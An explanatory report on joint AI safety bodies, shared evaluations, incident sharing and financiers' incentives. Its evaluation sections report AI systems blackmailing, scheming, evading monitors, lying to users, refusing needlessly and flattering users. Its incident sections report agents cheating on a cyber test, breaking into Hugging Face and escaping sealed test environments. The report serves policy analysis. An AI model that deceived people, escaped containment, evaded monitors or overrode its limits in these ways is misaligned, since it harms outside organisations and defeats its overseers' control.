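# Industry consortia for shared AI safety infrastructure and the role of financiers

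## What a joint safety body is and who finances AI developers

A joint safety body is an organisation that several AI companies set up or fund to do safety work together. That work can mean testing models for dangerous abilities, warning one another about attacks and accidents, or writing rules that every member promises to follow. The companies are rivals, and they build their models partly with money from shareholders, lenders and the firms that sell them chips and computing power. Insurers carry some of the risk. Any of these financiers may have reasons to push a developer towards or away from a joint body.

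### Frontier developers and the tests they might share

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, though definitions of the frontier vary. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing joint body, which its members fund through fees, uses a threshold that moves as models improve. In *Our mission*, it counts as "frontier" any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a transparency law, sets a fixed threshold by defining a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

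With a fixed threshold, a company can tell before training whether it will cross it, but the threshold becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the leaders will cross 10^26 operations, and an unusually efficient developer might build a strong model without reaching it. California's legislators seem to have expected this, since the state's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. A moving threshold keeps up with the field but leads to arguments about which benchmarks count.

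Safety infrastructure is what developers use to find and reduce dangerous behaviour in models: tests, data, secure computing, channels for reporting incidents, and auditors. "Dangerous" needs a threshold too. In California a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers three sorts of incident:

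- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can or will do something dangerous. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published one that used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AI models try to attack. AISI's earlier and easier simulation, The Last Ones, required 32 steps through a weakly defended network, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

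Each model started on an attacker's computer connected to the network but with no login for it. Without hints, it had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's administrator account, which would give control of that division's Windows machines. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

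The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network in real time, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

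Zero Energy is a government test, but it shows the economic case for pooling. AISI needed a specialist security company, SpecterOps, to help build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre to help review its design. Once the network existed, a successful run cost a few hundred dollars. Five developers who each built their own network would pay five times for what is presumably the expensive part, and their results would not be comparable. Access remains a problem because AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as the law firm Fladgate noted in its *AI Round-Up* (2026).

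### Four kinds of cooperation

Developers who work together may give up very little or a great deal, depending on the form of collaboration. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms that range from swapping incident reports to jointly pausing development. These fall into four kinds: exchanging information, sharing facilities, setting common standards, and agreeing to delay or withhold a model.

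Sharing information is the least binding form of cooperation. All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share news of threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A developer that takes part gives up some secrecy but still makes every decision about its own models. Because the exchange is voluntary, it can also withhold its most embarrassing incident. Legal reporting requirements are stricter. A frontier developer in California must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

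Developers share facilities when they use the same tests or computing, or open their models to one another's testers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's models. Felstead points out that these models were already public, so any warning came after release. By September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding version, in which each would let the other probe its commercial models and neither would keep the other's data. This version also covers only models already on sale, so any warning would again come after release. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, proposed that rivals test one another's models before release, which would demand more of developers but give them more information. Even then, a developer that receives bad results could do as it likes with them.

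Common standards take away some of that freedom. Members agree on which tests to run, what result counts as a failure and which safeguards must follow, and someone has to check that they comply. An industry can give that job to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that writes rules for its members and may enforce them. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the three companies are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the body that oversees US stockbrokers. Companies can also promise to follow standards without giving anyone the power to check. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside six governments and promised to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international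 declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. Google and Meta had not signed.

An agreement to delay or withhold a model is the most demanding kind for developers, because they lose revenue and may lose their lead. Felstead describes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If one fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. The other developers receive notice and halt similar work. Everyone investigates, and work resumes only once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of the scheme. One relies only on public pressure, one on a contract among the developers, one on separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor, and one on a legal requirement imposed by a government.

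A developer can hold a model back on its own. OpenAI did so on 28 September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found the model adept at lying to users. That decision did not oblige competitors to do anything, whereas a joint agreement would.

The scope of a commitment is separate from how binding it is. A signed contract to share incident reports may constrain a company more than a public pledge to pause "if necessary". Judging a proposed body therefore requires knowing what members must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens to a member that refuses.

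### Who finances developers, and what they stand to lose

A financier is anyone who supplies capital to a developer or bears financial risk for it. Shareholders own part of the company, lenders provide money for a fixed return, and insurers cover certain losses for a premium. Cloud and chip companies sell developers computing power, and some also buy shares in these customers, extend them credit or guarantee their debts. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power.

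| Financier | Gains if the developer thrives | Loses if a model causes serious harm | Has a say when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | A share of profits, with no ceiling | Up to the whole stake, and no more | The company raises money, elects directors or considers a sale |
| Lender | Interest and repayment, however large the profits | Some or all of the loan, if the company cannot pay | It signs or renews the loan, or the borrower breaks a covenant (a promise in the loan contract) |
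| Insurer | The premium | Valid claims, up to the policy's limit | It writes or renews the policy, or investigates a claim |
| Supplier that invests | Sales, plus a rising stake | A customer, unpaid bills, the stake and any guarantee | It negotiates supply, adds capacity or joins a funding round |

Between these moments, most financiers can do little more than ask questions. But shareholders have continuing influence through the board, whose directors they normally elect, and boards are taking on a safety role. The six companies that signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety pledges, aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

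The same accident can cost shareholders, lenders and victims very different amounts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has assets worth $100 billion and owes lenders $40 billion without collateral, so the shareholders' stake is worth $60 billion. A court then holds the company liable for damage caused by one of its models. If the damages are $30 billion, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the lenders lose nothing. If the damages are $80 billion, the company owes $120 billion in total but has only $100 billion. The shareholders lose their whole stake, the lenders recover about $33 billion and the victims about $67 billion. If the damages are $300 billion, the shareholders still lose $60 billion, but the lenders recover only about $12 billion and the victims about $88 billion, less than a third of their damages.

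So shareholders have no financial reason to care how much damage an accident does beyond the first $60 billion. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. The potential gains from taking risks further weaken shareholders' incentive to be careful. If skipping a round of tests would double the company's assets to $200 billion, their stake would grow to $160 billion, while the lenders would still get $40 billion. Lenders should therefore be more cautious than shareholders, but collateral can reduce their caution. A lender with first claim on a data centre worth $40 billion gets its money back in all three cases, as long as the building and its chips hold their value. An insurer with a $20 billion policy would lose all $20 billion in either of the two worse cases. In the $80 billion case, its payment would be just enough to cover the lenders'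 and victims' remaining losses.

A real accident would also shrink the $100 billion in this example, because much of a young developer's worth lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff, and staff can leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance business, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay and that most of the startups could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, survival would depend on whether their backers put in more money or rushed to withdraw. These judgements use figures from mid-2025 and are out of date for Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's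 *AISN #86*. A $20 billion liability would probably not bankrupt Anthropic now, though a much larger one still could.

Insurers are less exposed to a catastrophe than their role suggests. Trout expects existing policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as false statements by a chatbot or copyright violations. Those policies almost certainly do not cover war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure. Victims, shareholders and perhaps lenders would bear most of the loss from the worst outcomes.

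Harm caused by one developer can also cost the backers of the others money. Trout compares the danger to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. Legal risk can also spread. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together over the risk that the companies lose control of their systems. A financier with money in several developers therefore has a reason to want joint testing.

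Financiers who support safety testing may still oppose delaying a model's release. A delay reduces shareholders' profits, slows a chip supplier's sales and leaves the developer with less income to repay its lenders. An insurer loses little from a delay and may avoid a claim. These positions are inferred from each party's financial interests, and actual financiers may behave differently.

### Pooling safety work and merging companies

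Companies in a joint safety body share tests or standards but remain independent, each with its own owners, products, prices and research. A merger puts all of these under one owner. A safety engineer might notice little difference at first, since in both cases one team tests models that rival companies developed. But a merger also removes a competitor, which may ease the pressure to hurry but leaves one fewer company to catch the other's mistakes. It is also much harder to break up a merged company than for a developer to leave a joint body.

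A promise in OpenAI's charter falls somewhere between the two. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so the help could range from lending researchers to something close to a merger.

Financiers may favour either route for reasons unrelated to safety. An investor who holds shares in several developers gains from pooled testing if it makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, and may also gain from a merger, because less competition tends to mean higher prices. A lender to a struggling developer will often prefer a takeover by a company rich enough to repay the loan, and the credit strain of 2026 has made such a takeover more likely. A chip supplier might resist the same takeover, because two competing developers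 tend to order more chips than one merged company.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **26 July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum, as The Star reports in *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023).
- **28 March 2025:** The Forum announces its information-sharing agreement.
- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **Mid-September 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown in AI development.
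- **15 September 2026:** OpenAI confirms work on a standards body.
- **28 September 2026:** OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*.
- **12 November 2026:** Four advocacy groups sue five developers.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic sells shares to the public.
- **1 December 2026:** AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.
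- **3 December 2026:** The White House announces the accord's first deadlines.

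## Choosing what to share

A joint body has to decide which tests to share, whether members should test one another's models, what they should report when something goes wrong, where to run dangerous experiments and which software to develop together. The best things to share are expensive to make and cheap to copy, and they reveal little about the company that uses them. A set of biology test questions fits that description much better than privileged access to a rival's unreleased model.

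Sharing carries three risks. Competitors may learn trade secrets, and outsiders may learn how to do harm. Test answers may also end up in a model's training data, in which case a good score only shows that the model was trained on the answers. Developers have mostly responded to these risks by not sharing. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of their safety testing still happened in-house in mid-November 2026.

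### Test suites

A test suite is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. To share one, a joint body first hires specialists to write the items and check the answers, so the industry pays for that work only once. Other experts then review the collection for hazards, since even a question about growing a virus may reveal dangerous information. The body then either sends the suite to each developer's safety team or keeps it and asks for access to the models.

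The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of the first approach. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum now manages. Its 322 questions are requests for practical help with problems in virus research and come with original micrographs and photographs. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

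Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to take. This arrangement helps a developer see which steps a model makes easier, but it would help an attacker see the same thing. When the Forum published its annual report, the dataset was still awaiting a review of its information hazards. The Forum has proposed three tiers for the results of biological tests: those made public, those shared only with trusted experts, and those kept inside the company.

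If a test of dangerous knowledge leaks, a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. If a test of behaviour leaks, such as one that checks whether a model lies under pressure, a model may behave well only in the scenarios it has seen and so look safer than it is. The second error is worse because it gives people false reassurance. A consortium can prevent both errors by keeping the questions secret, but then it has to run the test itself, and developers have to give it access to their unreleased models. A compromise is to publish sample questions, keep the rest secret and replace some of them every year.

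### Testing one another's models

In cross-testing, two developers agree to give each other access to their models through an API, the channel that software uses to reach a model, and to turn off some of the filters that would normally block harmful requests. Each then runs its own tests on the other's models, shows the other the results to catch misunderstandings, and publishes them. This saves little money, because both companies still have to build their own tests, but it gives each company a second set of tests designed by people who did not build its models.

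OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published their findings that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safety filters outside the models, so the results describe the models themselves and not the products that most people used.

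Anthropic mainly used an AI agent that played a user in thousands of simulated conversations, which another copy of Claude then scored. It also used hand-built scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak documents. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. OpenAI tested whether the Claude models put an operator's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting forbidden answers), invented facts, or schemed (deceived people or broke rules to reach a goal).

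| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
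| Scheming in 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Lowest average rates for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4; almost no difference between the companies |

Neither company found a disaster. Bowman and colleagues judged that no model was egregiously misaligned and that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried them more. When a system prompt encouraged it, these two models often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs and bombs, and a plain request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, at times even when the users seemed delusional. The misuse result is probably the most reliable, because Bowman and colleagues found their automated scores most consistently reasonable there and OpenAI acknowledged that the finding matched problems it was already working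 on.

The results are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies. Anthropic's test software delivered tools to the models as plain text, in a format its engineers had optimised for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also had to modify the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates are not comparable with those of other models. OpenAI had the opposite problem, since it had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which put each of 60 questions in about 20 ways, the Claude models seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the errors by hand, OpenAI attributed most of that gap to mistakes by its automated grader.

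A developer has to decide whether joint testing is worth the effort. OpenAI valued the tests on subjects it would not normally have covered, such as whistleblowing by a model, while Anthropic's results mostly confirmed its existing priorities. Both companies reported that their next models did better on misuse and sycophancy. Neither showed that the tests caused the improvement, and work on those models was presumably well advanced by then. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of their testing, because it requires a lot of organising and experience with unfamiliar models. They thought releasing test materials openly would reach more developers with less effort.

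Cross-testing also carries the greatest risk of leaking trade secrets. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and can train a cheaper imitation on its answers, a practice called distillation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude and accused it of breaking the terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. In 2026 the two companies discussed a ban on keeping data, but it would be hard to enforce because a company cannot easily prove that its rival has deleted everything.

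Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because if a rival documents a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, argues that this makes voluntary cross-testing unstable, since a company that stays out has no such record to explain. The argument has some force, but a court might also fault a company for declining to look for known kinds of danger.

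Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a second round by early December 2026, and accounts of the attempt conflict. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the plan in September. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) drew on that report and described the talks as ongoing. Ehsan relied on a programme's summary of the news and wrote that the companies reached the contract stage, then dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

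Both companies have also turned to independent evaluators, who can see far more than a rival could in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may examine source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the task. Developers worry that these outsiders will pass secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes one remedy under discussion, which would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but remove much of the benefit of pooling, since an evaluator who has seen two developers' mistakes can warn a third. Whether such evaluators are independent enough is a separate governance problem.

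### Incident and vulnerability reports

Suppose a developer discovers a phrase that makes its model explain how to culture a pathogen. The developer writes a report, leaving out customers' data and anything that reveals how it trains models, and sends it to a trusted intermediary, which passes it to the other members. They try the phrase on their own models and fix those that fail. Otherwise, each member would have to discover the weakness for itself, possibly after someone had exploited it. But until every member has fixed its models, anyone who obtains the report could use it to attack those that are still vulnerable. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell one another, so members need rules about what a report can contain.

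The Frontier Model Forum is the main test of this idea. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each has one board seat. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Under the March 2025 agreement, vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and threats include attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Worrying capabilities include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action.

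In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum's staff had also used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful research. They planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

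The Forum did all this with operating revenue of only $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In late 2023, its four founding members and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million pool for research. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025, or roughly $400,000 each on average. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it would close. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, including a May 2026 brief on incident reporting.

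Outsiders can read the briefs and count the grants, but they cannot tell whether the information-sharing works. The agreement is not public, and Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange operates. The Forum has not disclosed how many reports members sent, which members sent them, how quickly warnings reached other members or how many models changed as a result. It could publish at least the totals and the typical delay without helping an attacker. Anyone judging a new joint body should ask for those figures from the first year.

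The best-documented use of the channel has a commercial motive as well as a security one. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that distil their models. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. US officials estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Copied models may also lack safeguards. The case shows that rivals will cooperate when an outsider is hurting all of them, but it is weaker evidence that a company will report its own failures, because doing so would embarrass it and help its competitors.

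Events in the summer of 2026 would have been a good test of that. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at the end of the month reports emerged of two incidents involving Anthropic's models. It is not publicly known whether either company warned the others through the Forum. The three categories do not clearly require a warning, since they name attacks on models and dangerous abilities but not accidents during a developer's own tests. A new agreement should name those accidents.

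### Secure computing for tests

Developers might also want to share a place to run tests because those incidents showed that weak containment can harm outsiders and set back a developer's own work by weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered the real systems of outside organisations. In one of the incidents reported in July, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

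A joint body would build one isolated network and have specialists attack it before any model arrived. A developer would then either copy its model into the facility in encrypted form or connect to it from its own computers. Tests would run without internet access, and staff would inspect whatever left the building and delete any copied model afterwards. Members would share the cost of the hardware and of people who know how to contain a capable model. Felstead adds that pooled computing helps smaller companies and keeps computing power available for safety work when supply is short.

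A developer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are among its most valuable secrets. The facility could become the industry's most attractive target because one break-in could expose several companies' weights at once. If models stay on their owners' computers, a break-in exposes less, but each test is then only as well contained as the owner's systems. A government could run the facility instead, as Britain does through AISI. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models, though people in the industry doubt that it has enough expertise or money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

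#### Illustration: when a shared facility pays for itself

In this invented example, a test facility costs $60 million a year, and a developer that builds its own pays all of it. Members of a joint facility split that cost equally, but membership costs each of them another $40 million a year in legal work, secure access and delay.

| Members | Share of facility | Cost of membership | Total per member | Compared with building alone |
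|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million | $10 million more |
| 3 | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million | the same |
| 4 | $15 million | $40 million | $55 million | $5 million less |
| 6 | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million | $10 million less |

With *n* members, each saves 60 − (60/*n* + 40) = 20 − 60/*n* million dollars. The saving is zero at three members and stays below $20 million however many join. Reducing the cost of membership is usually an easier way to increase the saving than recruiting. Going from four members to six saves each an extra $5 million, whereas cutting the membership cost by a quarter, from $40 million to $30 million, immediately saves each another $10 million. A standard contract or a guaranteed turnaround time might reduce the cost by that much. If membership costs $60 million or more, sharing saves no money, regardless of the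 number of members.

The table omits two costs that could change the answer. If every member after the first adds $10 million to the facility's running costs, the break-even point rises from three members to five. A developer that sees a 1% chance each year of losing secrets worth $1 billion to a leak should count that as a cost of $10 million a year, which on the original figures would raise the break-even point to six members. But a shared facility also produces comparable results across companies, and it may contain models better than any member could alone. Those benefits might justify joining even at a small loss.

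The Forum's entire revenue in 2025 would have paid for less than three weeks of this facility. A budget of that size is enough to write guidance and pass on warnings, but not to run a laboratory.

### Shared safety tools

Safety teams also need software that runs tests, monitors a model in use for bad behaviour or searches for flaws automatically. A developer that wants to share such a tool removes the parts specific to its own systems and releases the code. Others adapt it to their models and send back corrections. The 2025 exercise showed that sharing tools could save work, since Anthropic's results suffered from software designed around Claude, and OpenAI concluded that standard testing software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic was already working to release SHADE-Arena, its blackmail scenarios and its auditing agent.

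Testing programs are among the safer things to share because they reveal little about how a company trains its models. Monitoring programs are riskier to share, since anyone who knows what they detect can try to evade them. Developers could publish a monitoring program but keep its settings private, or share it only within the joint body. Sharing recorded incidents would also be useful. Kumari describes how OpenAI tested its monitoring systems against real and simulated cases, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. A common library of such cases would let every member check its monitors against accidents elsewhere, if companies were willing to contribute their own.

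Some tools are too dangerous for open release, but restricting them to a group can favor its members. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium whose members use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not offer to the public, to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. *The “Safety” Cartel* presents this as possible gatekeeping, in which a safety measure also gives insiders a commercial advantage. The restriction had an obvious security reason, since attackers could also use the model to find flaws. But a joint body that restricts a tool should publish its conditions for access and let any company that meets them apply, including the founders' competitors.

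### Shared tests and shared blind spots

If developers pool their tests and all use the same suite, they will all miss whatever problems it misses. They may also adjust their models until they pass, which would raise the scores and make those gaps harder to notice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, on how hard it is to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which it took place. If the whole industry relied on one suite, this limitation would affect every developer.

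How much risk a shared test suite adds depends on whether developers share their findings. Suppose three developers' models have the same flaw, and any given suite has a one-in-five chance of missing it. If all three use the same suite, the chance that they all miss the flaw is one in five. If each uses its own suite, and the suites fail independently, that chance falls to 1 in 125. But unless the developers tell each other what they find, each one's chance of missing the flaw is still one in five. Real suites also overlap, because their designers read the same research, so separate suites add less protection than in this example.

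Some evidence supports the objection. In 2025 Anthropic tested for behaviour that OpenAI had not made a priority, and Bowman and colleagues doubted that any one team could explore all the useful tests. Methods also go out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic's researchers warned that tests using a single prompt may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. If the industry had settled on a suite of single-prompt tests a few years earlier, every developer would have had the same gap.

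Supporters of pooling can reply that every member could run a small common core of tests while keeping its own and inventing more. The core would mainly cover dangers that everyone recognises and that require rare expertise to test for, such as expertise in virology. When one company's private test caught something the core had missed, the joint body would add a version of that test to the core. This would save members from duplicating the most expensive work and leave room for different approaches elsewhere.

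That reply is convincing as long as members keep running their own separate tests. A company under pressure to release a model may treat the minimum as sufficient, especially if customers and officials look only at the common score. A joint body can discourage this by keeping the core small, changing part of it regularly and asking members to disclose what else they tested. It could also reserve some of its budget for outside testers who have not seen the core.

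Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would rather each company took responsibility for its own products. That would preserve a variety of tests, but nobody could compare the results or know which tests a company had skipped. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI leans towards a common minimum. It would set practical benchmarks for the safety promises of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and help developers test models before release. In September 2026 the three companies were still considering whether the authority should also assess models itself, according to ETV Bharat. If it does, it will need secure computing and access to unreleased models, which will expose its members to larger costs and leaks.

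## Getting developers to join and stay

It is much easier to keep developers in an agreement to share costs than in one that requires restraint. A developer that leaves a shared test facility has to pay for its own, whereas one that leaves an agreement to delay risky models can release its next one early and still benefit from its rivals' caution.

### Why costs are easier to share than restraint

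A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. If a developer holds back a dangerous model, its competitors are safer too, so each company is tempted to free ride on others' safety work without paying for it or accepting the same limits. Free riding is less of a problem for a test facility because its members can exclude anyone who does not pay.

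The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to provide public goods that every member wants. Each member bears the whole cost of its own contribution but gets only part of the benefit. A small group may still succeed if one member would gain by providing the good alone. In a larger group, contributors need a private reward, which Olson called a selective incentive. The American Medical Association's lobbying helped all doctors, but the association attracted members partly with its journals and its help against malpractice suits.

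Cost-sharing gives developers a selective incentive, meaning a benefit that only members receive. In the earlier example of a six-member test facility, leaving would cost a developer $10 million a year. Cheating is also easy to spot, because an unpaid bill is obvious immediately, whereas a company may be able to hide a training run.

With restraint, leaving can pay. In July 2026 Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the developers' choice to a well-known problem in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each does better still by defecting while the others cooperate. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had analysed AI safety as a problem of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies can change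 the payoffs, and that a developer is more likely to cooperate when:

- it trusts the others to cooperate
- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates
- it loses a lot if nobody does
- it loses little if it cooperates and the others do not
- it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate

The last two explain much of the difference between a laboratory and a slowdown. A developer whose partner quits the laboratory loses part of a saving, but one that delays a model while a rival releases its own may lose customers permanently. Askell and her co-authors recommended that developers collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, which would also build trust while little is at stake. That trust may not extend to harder commitments, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently not repeated their 2025 cross-tests.

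### A model with six firms

*On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues, treats a price cartel as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett applied the same test to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), because no world government can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in it. Developers in a voluntary agreement are in a similar position.

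Suppose there are six identical firms. Restraint, such as holding a model back for extra tests, costs a firm $50 million. Each firm that restrains itself makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth $20 million to every firm, including itself. The firms first decide whether to join a coalition. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and do so only if that leaves them better off than if none of them did.

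With *k* restrained members, each member nets $(20*k* − 50) million and each outsider gets $20*k* million. A firm that restrains itself alone loses $30 million, and two firms that do so lose $10 million each, so restraint is profitable only with at least three members.

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | A member would get by leaving | Total gain for all six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
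| 3 | $10 million | $60 million | $0 | $210 million |
| 4 | $30 million | $80 million | $60 million | $280 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $100 million | $80 million | $350 million |
| 6 | $70 million | no outsiders | $100 million | $420 million |

A group of three members is stable. If one left, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would lose its $10 million net gain. No outsider would gain by joining, since it already gets $60 million and would net only $30 million as the fourth member. A group of four is unstable because each member nets $30 million but would get $60 million by leaving, since the remaining three would still find restraint worthwhile. With five or six members, leaving also gains a member $30 million, because it saves the $50 million cost of restraint and gives up only the $20 million that its own restraint was worth to it.

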